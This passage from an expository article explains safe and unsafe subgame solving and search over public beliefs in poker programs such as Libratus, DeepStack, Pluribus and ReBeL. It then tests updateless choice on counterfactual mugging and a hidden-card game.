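where *w(I)* is everybody else's factor in reaching *I*, and the margin includes gifts. In Coin Toss, Sam's best reply to the maxmargin policy enters with Tails. The margin there is 0.25 and *w(I)* is 0.5, so exploitability should fall by at least 0.125. It falls by exactly this amount, from 0.5 to 0.375. With the reach method the margin is 0.5, and exploitability falls by 0.25.

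### Using estimated values

All these caps are based on what the opponent could earn against the blueprint, so they are too high when the blueprint is poor. For example, Ruth's blueprint lets an opponent with a Tails coin earn 0.5, but she could hold that opponent to −0.5.

If the program knew what each of Sam's coins would be worth against the best policy available to her, the opt-out payments would be 0.5 for Heads and −0.5 for Tails. The first requires *q* ≥ 1/4 and the second *q* ≤ 1/4, so re-solving would have to return *q* = 1/4, and the program would recover the best policy from the values alone.

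It doesn't know those values, but a poor blueprint can still estimate them well. Brown and Sandholm solved a version of hold'em that ends after the second betting round, in which one seat wins 37 mbb/h with perfect play. They also solved an abstraction 0.02% as large. The resulting policy was exploitable by 21 mbb/h in that seat and by 112 mbb/h in the other, yet the abstraction's solution gave an estimated game value of 35 mbb/h.

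They prove that if every estimate is within Δ of the true value, maxmargin solving gives

exploitability ≤ exploitability of the best achievable policy + 2Δ,

where the best achievable policy may differ from the blueprint only inside the subgames. Suppose, for example, that the program estimates Sam's values at 0.3 and −0.3 instead of 0.5 and −0.5, so that Δ = 0.2. Maxmargin then has Ruth guess Heads with probability 0.35. She concedes 0.1, well within the bound of 0.4.

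This guarantee differs in that the new policy can be more exploitable than the blueprint if the estimates are bad. The theorem only limits how far the new policy falls short of the best achievable one. Brown and Sandholm accept the risk because caps that are always safe tend to make the program play too cautiously.

They also found that solutions can fit the estimates too closely. Suppose the program estimates that two of the opponent's hands are worth 1 and 10. One policy would lower these values slightly, to 0.99 and 9.99. Another would raise the first to 1.01 but cut the second to 0. Strict caps force the program to choose the first policy, although the estimate is probably off by much more than 0.01. To address this, they draw the opt-out payments from a probability distribution around the estimates, so that small violations are penalized only slightly.

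### What the experiments found

Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability directly in simplified versions of hold'em with two or three betting rounds and few bet sizes. They merged the hands in the last round into 200 to 30,000 buckets and computed a blueprint. Then they solved every subgame that starts when that round's cards are dealt, without merging hands. The table shows exploitability in mbb/h for five of their nine tests.

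| Method | Small two-round game, 30,000 buckets | Large two-round game, 200 buckets | Large two-round game, 2,000 buckets | Large two-round game, 30,000 buckets | Three-round game, 20,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 9.1 | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe solving | 0.6 | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Re-solving | 5.4 | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Maxmargin | 4.3 | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
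| Reach with maxmargin | 4.1 | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Re-solving with estimated values | 2.4 | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 | 76.4 |
| The same, with gifts and a distribution of errors | 2.3 | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving beat all three provably safe methods in eight of the nine tests, often by a wide margin. In the three-round game, it removed more than three quarters of the blueprint's exploitability, while the best safe method removed about a third. Researchers had known about safe methods for three years before Libratus, but according to Brown and Sandholm, nobody used them in practice because they did worse than unsafe solving in matches.

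In the ninth test, the large two-round game with 30,000 buckets, unsafe solving raised exploitability from 41.4 to 396.8, even though it had worked well in the same game with coarser blueprints. Nobody can measure exploitability in full-sized poker, so anyone using unsafe solving there would not know if this had happened.

The methods in the last two rows mostly match unsafe solving but avoid its disastrous result. The full combination did better than unsafe solving in six of the nine tests and never made the blueprint worse. The Libratus paper lists its results as safe solving, but the method uses estimates, so it lacks the strict guarantee. Brown and Sandholm's lowest figure for the ninth test, 8.8, comes from a version that departs further from safe solving. The shared cards lead to 1,755 different subgames, and dividing each gift safely among them leaves most of it unused, so this version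 multiplies the gifts by 1,755. This usually helped, but in a separate test, multiplying them by 100,000 gave a worse result than ignoring them altogether.

### Responding to unexpected bets

The same technique lets a program answer a bet that its abstraction leaves out. The program builds a new subgame that starts after the actual bet, instead of rounding the bet to a nearby size. For each hand, the opponent's opt-out payment is the estimated value of the best action available to him within the abstraction. The program therefore tries to make him no better off for having chosen the unusual size. If he makes another bet outside the abstraction later in the hand, the program repeats the procedure. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving.

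The test used a two-round game with bets of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 times the pot. One player's abstraction left out the 0.75 bet, but the other player could use all three sizes.

| Response to the missing bet size | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the pseudo-harmonic mapping | 1,465 |
| Re-solving | 150 |
| Unsafe solving | 148 |
| Maxmargin | 122 |
| Reach with maxmargin | 119 |

Rounding was about ten times as exploitable as any form of subgame solving. The differences among the subgame-solving methods were small by comparison. Unsafe solving again did fairly well, but it needed a larger subgame. It uses the blueprint to infer the opponent's hand from a bet, and the blueprint has no probabilities for bets it doesn't include. So the program had to go back to the point before the bet, add the new size, and solve from there. If the first bet of the hand were missing from the blueprint,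 the program would have to solve the whole game again.

Libratus solved a new subgame after every bet from the third round on. It also changed all its own bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8% from hand to hand, so its opponents kept facing new sizes. A group including Burch independently developed DeepStack, which used a similar method from the first round on. DeepStack estimated values with a neural network so that it did not have to search to the end of the hand.

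According to a note in the Libratus paper, the program used unsafe solving once per hand, when it first reached the third round, because unsafe solving often works well and needs less precomputed information. It used safe solving for the rest of the hand. Libratus's win over the professionals is therefore evidence for the combination of the two methods, not for the safety theorems, which do not cover the unsafe step.

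### Choosing among the solutions

In Coin Toss, re-solving allows a range of policies, and some concede twice as much as others. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows that this is a general problem. An augmented subgame typically has infinitely many equilibria, which all have the same value there but can differ widely in exploitability once the program uses them in the full game. In many of these equilibria, the opponent always opts out with certain hands. As long as the program respects the caps, its play against those hands makes no difference in the augmented subgame, but it matters in the real game, where the opponent can't opt out.

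They solve this by making the opponent enter with every hand at least occasionally, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. The program then gains by playing well against all his hands. How well this works depends on how often he enters with each hand relative to the others. They recommend using the blueprint's frequencies, which brings back the information that unsafe solving relies on but keeps the caps.

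Kubíček and colleagues tested the method on three small games, including Leduc hold'em, with 45 blueprints for each game. It never increased exploitability and in some cases more than halved it. Re-solving with the blueprint's frequencies did about as well as unsafe solving but could not do worse than the blueprint. Unsafe solving did well with poor blueprints and lost its advantage as the blueprints improved. In matches on two larger games, unsafe solving did well in one and badly in the other, and maxmargin did the reverse. Re-solving with the blueprint's frequencies did well in both. They have not yet tried the method on Texas hold'em.

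In Coin Toss, the blueprint's frequencies can also be misleading. Sam's blueprint plays Heads more often than Tails, so in the refined solution Ruth guesses Heads as often as the caps allow, with probability 3/4. She then concedes 0.5, the same as with the blueprint and the worst result in the safe range. The method is still safe, but here it assumes that Sam keeps playing coins he should sell.

Kubíček and colleagues also dispute the common view that maxmargin improves on re-solving. Every maxmargin solution is a re-solving solution, but maxmargin may exclude the best ones. In Coin Toss, for example, re-solving allows a guessing probability of 1/2, which concedes 0.25, while maxmargin requires 5/8, which concedes 0.375. They attribute this to a bias in maxmargin, which prioritizes hands by how much the program can improve on the blueprint against them rather than by how much they matter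 in the full game.

Both methods can also fail to improve a bad blueprint. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, the first player chooses in secret and the second player's blueprint is to always play rock. A first player who chooses scissors gets −1 against this blueprint. The caps prevent that value from rising, and only always playing rock keeps it at −1. Re-solving and maxmargin therefore both return the blueprint, even though paper beats it every time. The safety guarantee holds, but no policy in the game is more exploitable than this blueprint.

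### Why unsafe solving fails

Unsafe solving conditions on the players having reached the subgame, and it treats the opponent's earlier policy as fixed. Either or both might explain why it fails. Coin Toss is small enough that we can change one without changing the other.

Suppose first that Ruth chooses her guess before the toss, without conditioning on Sam's decision to play, but still assumes that he follows his blueprint. If she always guesses Heads, she gains 1 with probability 0.375 and loses 1 with probability 0.25, for an average of +0.125. Always guessing Tails averages −0.125, and any mixture falls in between. She should therefore always guess Heads, as before, and Sam can still exploit her for 0.75. With perfect recall and a fixed opponent, judging a choice with or without conditioning on the opponent's move always gives the same answer.

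Now suppose she waits until Sam has played, but makes no assumption about how he decided. He may have played only Heads coins, only Tails coins or any mixture. She then gets the best worst case by guessing Heads and Tails with probability 1/2 each, which concedes 0.25.

| Ruth's point of view | Sam's policy fixed by the blueprint | Sam free to choose any policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | Always Heads, concedes 0.75 | Heads with probability 1/4, concedes 0 |
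| After Sam plays | Always Heads, concedes 0.75 | Heads with probability 1/2, concedes 0.25 |

Unsafe solving therefore fails because it assumes a fixed policy. Removing that assumption alone eliminates two thirds of the damage, whereas removing only the conditioning has no effect. Kubíček and colleagues likewise attribute the lack of safety to the assumption that the opponent followed a fixed policy in the past.

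Conditioning matters once Sam is free to choose. If Ruth plans after he has played, her worst case no longer includes what he could have earned by selling, so she guards equally against Heads and Tails. If she plans before the toss, she can take into account that a Heads coin is worth 0.5 to him anyway and concentrate on guarding against Tails. Grünwald and Halpern describe the same disagreement between worst cases before and after an observation. The safe methods use opt-out payments and gifts to restore some of the missing information to the subgame.

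Modeling the opponent more accurately doesn't solve the problem either, because a best response to an equilibrium policy can be easy to exploit, as with an announced bluffing rate. In Burch's example, a program that knows the first player's equilibrium policy in rock-paper-scissors exactly may still settle on always playing rock. Caps from an equilibrium prevent this. Each of the first player's choices is worth 0 against an equilibrium reply, which sets each cap at 0, and always playing rock would raise the value of paper to 1.

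In equilibrium in Coin Toss, Sam plays Heads and Tails coins equally often, so either guess is worth the same to Ruth. If his blueprint had him play just 51 Heads coins for every 49 Tails coins, unsafe solving would still have her guess Heads every time.

This may also explain why unsafe solving can get worse as the blueprint improves. The closer the opponent's policy is to an equilibrium, the less it matters which of several actions the program takes against it, and the less unsafe solving is pushed toward frequencies that are hard to exploit. The increase to 396.8 mbb/h fits this account, since it came with the finest of the three blueprints for that game. But the experiments measured only how exploitable the policies were and didn't test this explanation.

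Safe methods still involve conditioning. In the solution to an augmented subgame, Ruth's guess is a best response to what she should believe when Sam enters. But the algorithm solves for Sam's entry strategy and Ruth's guess together, instead of taking his entry strategy from the blueprint.

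## Search over public beliefs

Libratus solved subgames during play only when it could calculate to the end of the hand, so it needed a detailed stored policy for the early betting rounds. Chess programs instead look a few moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach. To do the same in poker, DeepStack, Pluribus and later programs keep track of how likely a player is to hold each possible hand. The bets and shared cards alone aren't enough to define a position, because its value also depends on which hands would have led to it. The player's own cards can't define it either, because her opponent can't respond to cards he hasn't seen.

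### The public belief state

A public belief state consists of everything all players have seen and a probability distribution over each player's private cards. The probabilities are those of an observer who knows the players' policies but sees none of their private cards. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues built the poker program ReBeL around public belief states (*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, 2020).

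Suppose Ruth holds a strong, middling or weak hand, each with probability 1/3. Everyone knows Sam's hand, which loses only to the strong one. Ruth bets, following a policy of betting every time with the strong hand, a quarter of the time with the middling hand and half the time with the weak one.

| Ruth's hand | Before the bet | Chance of betting | Product | After the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
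| Strong | 1/3 | 1 | 4/12 | 4/7 |
| Middling | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/7 |
| Weak | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/12 | 2/7 |

The products add up to 7/12, which is the probability that she bets. Dividing each product by 7/12 gives the last column. If she had checked, the new probabilities would be 0, 3/5 and 2/5.

Now suppose Sam calls, and Ruth may check or make one last bet the size of the pot, counted as 1 chip. This is the one-bet bluffing game again, with Ruth holding the strong hand 4/7 of the time. She should bluff once for every two bets with the strong hand, so bluffs should make up 2/7 of all her hands. She can do this by betting every weak hand and checking every middling one. She then gains 6/7 of a chip on average whether Sam calls or folds. In general, if *p* is the probability of the strong hand, the position is worth 1.5 × *p* chips to her when *p* is at most 2/3, and 1 chip when *p* is higher.

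If Ruth's policy had been to make the first bet with every hand, each hand would still have probability 1/3 after the same bet and call, and the position would be worth only 0.5. The cards and the betting would be the same, so no function of those alone could give the right value in both cases. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that a neural network for evaluating such positions must take both players' distributions as input.

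Brown and colleagues explain the idea with a game in which each player gets one of 52 cards but only a referee may look at them. On her turn, a player announces how likely she would be to fold, call or raise with each card, 156 probabilities in all. The referee looks at her card and draws an action from the probabilities she gave for it. Everyone then updates the 104 probabilities for which card each player holds. Neither player has private information, so this is a game of perfect information, like chess, except that positions and moves are lists of probabilities. This game is strategically identical to the ordinary card game if the players know each other's policies. In real poker nobody announces a policy, which causes most of the difficulties described below.

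### A coordinator who sees no cards

Control theorists had worked out a similar construction for teams. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) consider several controllers who share a goal but observe different things. They imagine a coordinator who knows only the information that all the controllers share. The coordinator gives each controller a "prescription", a rule that maps the controller's private information to an action, and the controller applies it to what she has seen.

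In their simplest example, two controllers each see one shared bit and one private bit, and each chooses between two actions. A complete policy for one controller assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits, so each controller has 16 policies and there are 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator sees the shared bit before choosing prescriptions, so each prescription only has to cover the two values of the private bit. That leaves 4 × 4 = 16 pairs for each value of the shared bit, or 32 in all.

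Nayyar and colleagues contrast the coordinator with a designer, who plans every controller's complete rule before anyone has observed anything. They prove that the team does no worse when the coordinator waits for the public information, because every team policy corresponds to a coordinator's plan with the same expected cost, and vice versa. This resembles the earlier result about perfect recall, since the coordinator never forgets a public event or a prescription, and nobody is working against the team. To update beliefs, the coordinator has to know the earlier prescriptions, just as the calculation for Ruth needed her betting rates.

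Two-player poker has two coordinators with opposite interests, and neither sees the other's prescriptions. Waiting to plan can therefore lead to a worse result, as it did for Ruth in Coin Toss when she began planning only after Sam had played.

### What the program updates on

Suppose Ruth holds the weak hand. The probability of that hand was 1/3 before the deal, is 2/7 given the public events, and is 1 given her own cards. A program that searches over public beliefs uses 2/7. It has updated on the bet, the call and the shared cards, but it chooses a rule for all three hands as if it had not seen its own cards. It uses those cards only at the end, to look up which part of the rule applies.

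A program that put probability 1 on the weak hand couldn't work out how often to bluff, for the same reason as in the one-bet game. Ruth's rule depends on the 4/7 of cases in which she would hold the strong hand, even though she knows she holds the weak one.

Her own first bet is a public event, so the program also updates on its own behaviour. It lowers the probability of the middling hand because an observer who saw the bet would do so. A blueprint plans in advance for both the public events and the private cards. Search over public beliefs is therefore a mixed case, since the program conditions on the public events but plans across the possible private cards.

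### Beliefs that depend on the answer

The right rule for Ruth's second bet depends on the beliefs after her first one, which depend on how often she makes the first bet with each hand. The right rates for the first bet in turn depend on how much she can expect to gain from the second, so a program can't compute the beliefs first and the policy afterwards. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) identifies this dependence on earlier play as a complicating factor in depth-limited search.

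Counterfactual regret minimization can get around this within a single search because it already adjusts the policy repeatedly. The program starts with a provisional policy, computes the beliefs that policy implies at the search limit, evaluates the positions there, adjusts the policy and repeats. But the search also needs beliefs about the position where it starts, and those depend on the opponent's earlier actions, which followed a policy the program doesn't know. DeepStack, Pluribus and ReBeL handle this differently.

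### DeepStack: tracking what each hand may earn

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that stores no policy for the whole game. Each time the program has to act, it solves a new subgame, takes one action from the solution and discards the rest, a method called continual re-solving. Between decisions, it keeps only two lists. One gives the probability of each hand the program might hold. The other gives a cap on what the opponent may earn with each hand he might hold, like the opt-out payments in safe subgame solving.

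After DeepStack acts, it updates the probabilities of its own possible hands by Bayes' rule and takes new caps from its latest solution. When a shared card appears, it removes the hands that the card rules out and uses the caps computed for that card. After the opponent acts, it changes nothing, because the caps already allow for his best action with each hand and so remain valid whatever he did. DeepStack therefore doesn't need to infer his cards from his bets or assume anything about his policy.

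At the search limit, a neural network takes the pot, the shared cards and both players' distributions, and returns a value for every hand. The distributions change with every iteration of the search, so the program must query the network again each time. Moravčík and colleagues trained one network on 10 million random situations after the fourth shared card, then used it to help solve a million situations after the third card, on which they trained a second network.

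If the network's error is below ε and each search runs for *T* iterations, they prove that

exploitability < *k*₁ × ε + *k*₂ ÷ √*T*,

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ depend on the game. The theorem does not cover DeepStack as it actually played, because to save time it considered only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and betting everything. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this step voids the guarantee.

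In late 2016, 33 professionals played 44,852 hands against DeepStack, which won 492 mbb/h. It beat ten of the 11 players who completed the requested 3,000 hands, each by a statistically significant margin. Moravčík and colleagues also tested it with local best response, a method that uses a program's exact probabilities to find profitable replies. Local best response won more than 3,000 mbb/h from each of four programs based on abstraction but lost more than 350 mbb/h to DeepStack. This is encouraging, but local best response only gives a lower bound on exploitability, so the result can't show that DeepStack was hard to beat.

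DeepStack still has a complete policy in one sense. Its computation is deterministic up to the final random draw, so the probability of every action in every situation is fixed in advance, even though the program computes only the probabilities it needs.

### Pluribus: letting players change course at the limit

In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) point out that training DeepStack took more than a million core hours and that it never beat the earlier top programs. They propose a method that does not use a network that takes beliefs as input.

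"Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games" uses the example of a rock-paper-scissors variant in which scissors doubles the stakes. A program that searches one move ahead and assigns the equilibrium value, 0, to the position after every choice rates always playing rock as highly as the equilibrium strategy. The proposed remedy is to give the opponent one more decision at the search limit, where he picks one of several policies for the rest of the game. He has to make the same pick at all positions he can't tell apart. If the program always plays rock, he can now pick a policy that plays paper.

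In two-player zero-sum games, they prove that this recovers equilibrium play if the opponent can choose among all his deterministic policies. The proof assumes that the program is given the values of these policies against its own equilibrium policy, has followed that policy so far, and caps what the opponent can earn at the start of the search. In practice, fewer than ten policies were enough for excellent results. The opponent chooses separately at each information set, so ten options at 100 information sets give him 10^100 combinations. Their program ran on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and defeated two earlier top programs.

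Pluribus uses a six-player version of this search, in which the searching player also chooses a strategy at the depth limit. Brown and Sandholm (2019) give each player four options: the blueprint, and three variants that multiply the probability of folding, calling or raising, respectively, by five before rescaling. Pluribus also keeps a distribution over each player's 1,326 possible pairs of cards, including its own, from the point of view of an outside observer. It computes how it would play every possible hand, balancing them against each other, before acting on the hand it actually holds.

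Pluribus uses unsafe solving, which means it estimates its opponents' cards by assuming they have followed its own policy, so it has no guarantee even with two players. Brown and Sandholm add that unsafe solving makes the search about four times faster, because good players fold most hands immediately in six-player poker and the program doesn't need to plan for those hands. To limit the risk, Pluribus always searches from the start of the current betting round, which allows for opponents who have departed from its policy since then.

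Pluribus's own cards do affect the computation in one place. If an opponent makes a bet that the search left out, Pluribus adds the bet and solves the round again. The new solution might give zero probability to an action Pluribus has already taken, and its strategy after that action could then be nonsensical. Pluribus therefore fixes the probabilities of its past actions, but only for the hand it holds. With a different hand it would have fixed different probabilities, so the strategies it computes for different hands need not belong to a single balanced policy. Pluribus also plays the policy from the last iteration of the search but updates its beliefs with the average policy across iterations, so an observer who knew exactly how it played would arrive at slightly different beliefs.

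### ReBeL: learning values by self-play

DeepStack's network learned from randomly generated beliefs, most of which would never come up in a real hand. ReBeL's network learns from belief states reached during the program's own searches. ReBeL starts from the opening belief state and runs counterfactual regret minimization to a fixed depth. In every iteration, it computes the beliefs that the current policy implies at the depth limit and uses the network to estimate the values there. The values at the starting belief state, averaged over the iterations, become a training example. The program then moves to one of the belief states at the limit, drawn according to the policy of a random iteration, and searches again, repeating this until the hand ends. It uses a random iteration because the network has to be accurate for the beliefs that arise in intermediate iterations as well as in the final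 one.

The network returns a value for each hand because the search needs to use what each hand can earn. In Ruth's example, when *p* is below 2/3, the strong hand is worth 1.5 and the other two are worth 0. These values also show how the value of the whole position changes with the beliefs. Moving one percentage point of probability from the weak hand to the strong one adds 0.015. Brown and colleagues prove a general version of this relation for two-player zero-sum games.

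During training, the program controls both players, so it can compute the beliefs exactly from their policies. It can't do this against a human, whose policy it doesn't have. Assuming that the opponent follows a computed equilibrium policy would bring back the problem with unsafe solving, because a best reply to such a policy can be easy to exploit.

ReBeL avoids this by picking a random iteration of its search and assuming that both players followed that iteration's policies. In rock-paper-scissors, it may always play rock if it picks one iteration and always play paper if it picks another. Only the average over all possible picks has to be close to an equilibrium, and Brown and colleagues prove that it is, within a margin that depends on the network's error and the number of iterations. The opponent may know the whole algorithm but must not know which iteration ReBeL picked, just as player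 A in the bluffing game could announce how often she bluffs but not whether she is bluffing in a particular hand. The theorem covers only two-player zero-sum games.

ReBeL beat Dong Kim, the most successful of the four humans who had faced Libratus, by 165 mbb/h over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69. It also beat Slumbot by 45 mbb/h and Baby Tartanian8 by 9 mbb/h. In a simplified version of hold'em where Brown and colleagues could measure exploitability, ReBeL was about as exploitable as the strategy produced by 125 iterations of counterfactual regret minimization on the full game. A network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful in the same simplified game.

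### Too many hands to list

All these programs list every hand a player might hold. This is feasible in hold'em because there are only 1,624,350 ways to deal two cards to each of two players. In Fog of War chess, also known as dark chess, each player sees only her own pieces and the squares they can move to. As in Kuhn poker, a subgame has to include every position reached by repeatedly asking what each player might think the other considers possible. This set, called the common-knowledge closure, can be far too large to list.

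*Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021) presents a method, knowledge-limited subgame solving, that avoids listing every state that common knowledge leaves possible. One version solves only for states that are still possible given what the player herself has seen. A poker program that used this version would revise its play for the hand it holds and leave its play with other hands unchanged.

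The bluffing game shows why this can be risky. Suppose A's losing hands come in three equally common kinds, and her blueprint bluffs with a quarter of each, which guarantees her 0.625. When she holds one kind and keeps the other two at the blueprint's rate, her best policy is to bluff every time with the kind she holds. Her overall rate would then be (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) ÷ 3 = 1/2, which would guarantee 0.75. But she would reason the same way with either of the other kinds, so she would bluff with every losing hand and guarantee only 0.5. The paper restores safety by limiting the information sets at which the program may revise its policy. In experiments on medium-sized practical games, the method reduced exploitability even without this limit.

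*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, which builds on this line of work and is the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess. It defeated the previous best program and the world's best human player. At each move, Obscuro uses the policy it saved from its previous move as a blueprint and searches for a better one, subject to caps like those used in re-solving and maxmargin. Its success suggests that a program can do without a complete list of the hidden information each player might have, even in games where that information matters a lot.

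Update-equivalence planning makes the same adjustment at the current decision that a learning algorithm would make there while updating the policy for the entire game. The program gets the benefit of the full update but computes only the part it needs, without solving a subgame. *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023) reports better results than leading public-belief methods in Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The method also reduced approximate exploitability in small versions of two board games with hidden moves.

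Other programs play without search. In Stratego, players secretly arrange their pieces before the game, and there were too many possible arrangements for the search methods available in 2022. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead trained a network by self-play, with a method designed to approach an equilibrium, and reached the level of human experts. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler training method for a strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, their program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Such a network is a complete policy computed before play, like a blueprint, but the program doesn't work out a balanced rule for all its possible hands when it acts.

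These methods differ in how much of the policy they optimize at once. DeepStack and ReBeL compute a strategy for every hand consistent with the public events, as does Pluribus, except for the actions it has fixed. The narrow version of knowledge-limited solving revises only what the player would do given her own information, and update-equivalence planning adjusts a single decision. None of them directly compares complete policies for the whole game. When they come close to the policy that is best as judged before the deal, they do so through many local calculations. The theorems that connect those calculations to the whole game apply only under the conditions described above.

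## Updateless choice tested on small games

Decision theorists developed updateless choice for problems in which someone predicts what the player will do and acts on the prediction. Poker has no such predictor, but one can write some of these problems as game trees and run counterfactual regret minimization on them. The program's choice then depends on how one draws the tree.

### Counterfactual mugging

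In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) imagines a being called Omega that predicts people perfectly and never lies. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 after tails. The player learns about the game only after the coin has landed tails, and she will never meet Omega again.

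Judged from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × (−100) = 4,950 dollars,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Judged from after the toss, paying simply loses $100. Nesov notes that someone who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract that fined her $1,000 for refusing, but this player never had the chance. Dai made the mugging the first example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and an updateless agent pays. The commenters under Nesov's post disagreed about whether it should. One argued that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays has to pay when the time comes. Another replied that Omega had already tossed the coin, so paying could not improve her chance of getting the $10,000.

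An ordinary game tree can't directly express Omega's rule, because the payoff at the end of a path depends only on the moves along that path, and the player makes no move after heads. In *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (updateless decision theory), the LessWrong user cousin_it (2014) solves this by adding a decision node for Omega's simulation of the player. The simulated player hears exactly what the real player would hear after tails, so their decision nodes belong to the same information set.

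| Coin | Who decides | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | The simulated player | +10,000 | 0 |
| Tails | The real player | −100 | 0 |

The player has perfect recall in this tree, because she has seen and done nothing before either node that she could forget.

Each node has a chance factor of 0.5, so the counterfactual value of paying is 4,950 and of refusing is 0. A regret minimizer that starts by paying half the time has a current value of 2,475. Its regret is therefore +2,475 for paying and −2,475 for refusing, and it always pays from the second iteration on. With no opponent in the game, low regret also means the average policy is nearly as good as the best one. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, note that the best policy for a single player with perfect recall can be computed in time that grows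 only polynomially with the size of the tree.

But a player who updates would pay too. When Omega asks for the money, she can't tell whether she is the real player or the simulated one. Each possibility has probability 1/2, so she expects to gain 4,950 by paying, and the two ways of judging the choice agree as usual. The tree gives the updateless answer because of the assumptions that the player doesn't know whether she is a simulation and that a simulated player would care how much money the real one gets.

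Both assumptions can be disputed. If Omega never lies, a player who hears that the coin landed tails can conclude that she is not in the simulation. Omega might also predict her by reasoning about her character instead of simulating her, in which case nobody would ever be at the heads node. cousin_it acknowledges that some people accept the extra node while others think it leads to confusing questions about what an observation is.

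### Redrawing the tree

If the player could tell the simulation from reality, the two nodes would be separate information sets, and the best policy would be to pay in the simulation and refuse in reality, which is worth 5,000. An updateless player, comparing whole policies from before the toss, would choose the same policy and so refuse when Omega really asked. This tree describes a predictor that the player can fool, unlike Nesov's Omega.

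One could also leave out the simulation and treat the prediction as fixed. After heads, the player gets the $10,000 with some probability *p* that doesn't depend on her policy. The expected value of the game is 5,000*p* − 50 if she pays after tails and 5,000*p* if she refuses, so a regret minimizer refuses for every *p*.

Recomputing the prediction from the program's current policy after each iteration does not fix this. Suppose the program starts by paying half the time, so Omega pays out half the time after heads and the policy is worth 2,475. The regret calculation holds this prediction fixed, which makes paying worth 50 less than refusing, so the program refuses from the second iteration on. Omega then predicts a refusal, and the value of the policy falls to 0. The program has no regret because it compares paying and refusing under the same prediction, instead of comparing each policy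 under the prediction that policy would produce.

| How the tree treats the prediction | What the regret minimizer does when Omega really asks | Value according to the tree | Value if Omega predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and reality share an information set | Pays | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| Separate information sets | Refuses | 5,000 | 0 |
| Fixed chance *p* of a reward | Refuses | 5,000*p* | 0 |
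| Recomputed after every iteration | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

The solver's strategy is to pay only when the game tree makes the prediction depend on the player's choice. The person who builds the tree decides whether to include that dependence, and the solver computes a strategy from the tree it is given.

The person who draws the tree also has to decide which predictors to include. A commenter under Nesov's post invented No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the player meets No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is worth 4,950 × (1 − *p*) and refusing is worth 10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. A player who updates can ignore No-mega once she has met Omega, but an updateless player needs to know how likely she was to meet each of them.

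Another problem is whether copies of a player can randomize independently. In a comment on cousin_it's post, Scott Garrabrant describes two identical copies of a person who must each choose A or B and who win only if they choose differently. They win half the time if they can toss separate coins, but never if identical copies in identical situations always do the same thing. cousin_it's model lets the player randomize independently at every node. This makes no difference in the mugging, where the best policy is to pay every time, but anyone drawing a tree for other problems would have to choose between the two assumptions.

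### The hidden-card game

Garrabrant also devised a card game in which the same kind of dependence arises without a simulation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the game and calls it equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Player A gets a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to player B. B then states a probability *g* that the card is high. A loses *g*² dollars. B loses *g*² dollars if the card is low and (1 − *g*)² if it is high, so he does best by stating the probability he believes. They play only once. B can't see A, but he is very good at working out how she reasons.

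If A has a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she would always show a low card, B will know that a hidden card is high, and A will lose a full dollar whenever her card is high.

A never gains by showing a high card, because that costs her $1 and hiding it can't cost more. Let *r* be the probability that she shows a low card. B sees no card with probability 1/2 + (1 − *r*)/2 = (2 − *r*)/2, and the card is high in 1/2 of all games, so his honest guess when he sees nothing is

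*g* = (1/2) ÷ [(2 − *r*)/2] = 1/(2 − *r*).

A's expected loss is the probability that she hides the card times *g*²:

[(2 − *r*)/2] × [1/(2 − *r*)]² = 1/[2(2 − *r*)].

| How often A shows a low card (*r*) | B's guess when he sees no card | A's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | $0.25 |
| 1/4 | 0.571 | $0.286 |
| 1/2 | 0.667 | $0.333 |
| 3/4 | 0.8 | $0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 |

A does best by never showing her card. B's honest guesses average 1/2 over the two cards whatever A's policy is. For a fixed average, the mean of the squares is smallest when all the guesses are equal, so any policy that gives B information about the card costs A more than 25 cents.

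The game resembles the mugging because hiding a low card costs A 25 cents that showing it would save, but cuts her loss with a high card from $1 to 25 cents. A player who compares the two options after seeing her low card counts only the cost.

### What self-play does with it

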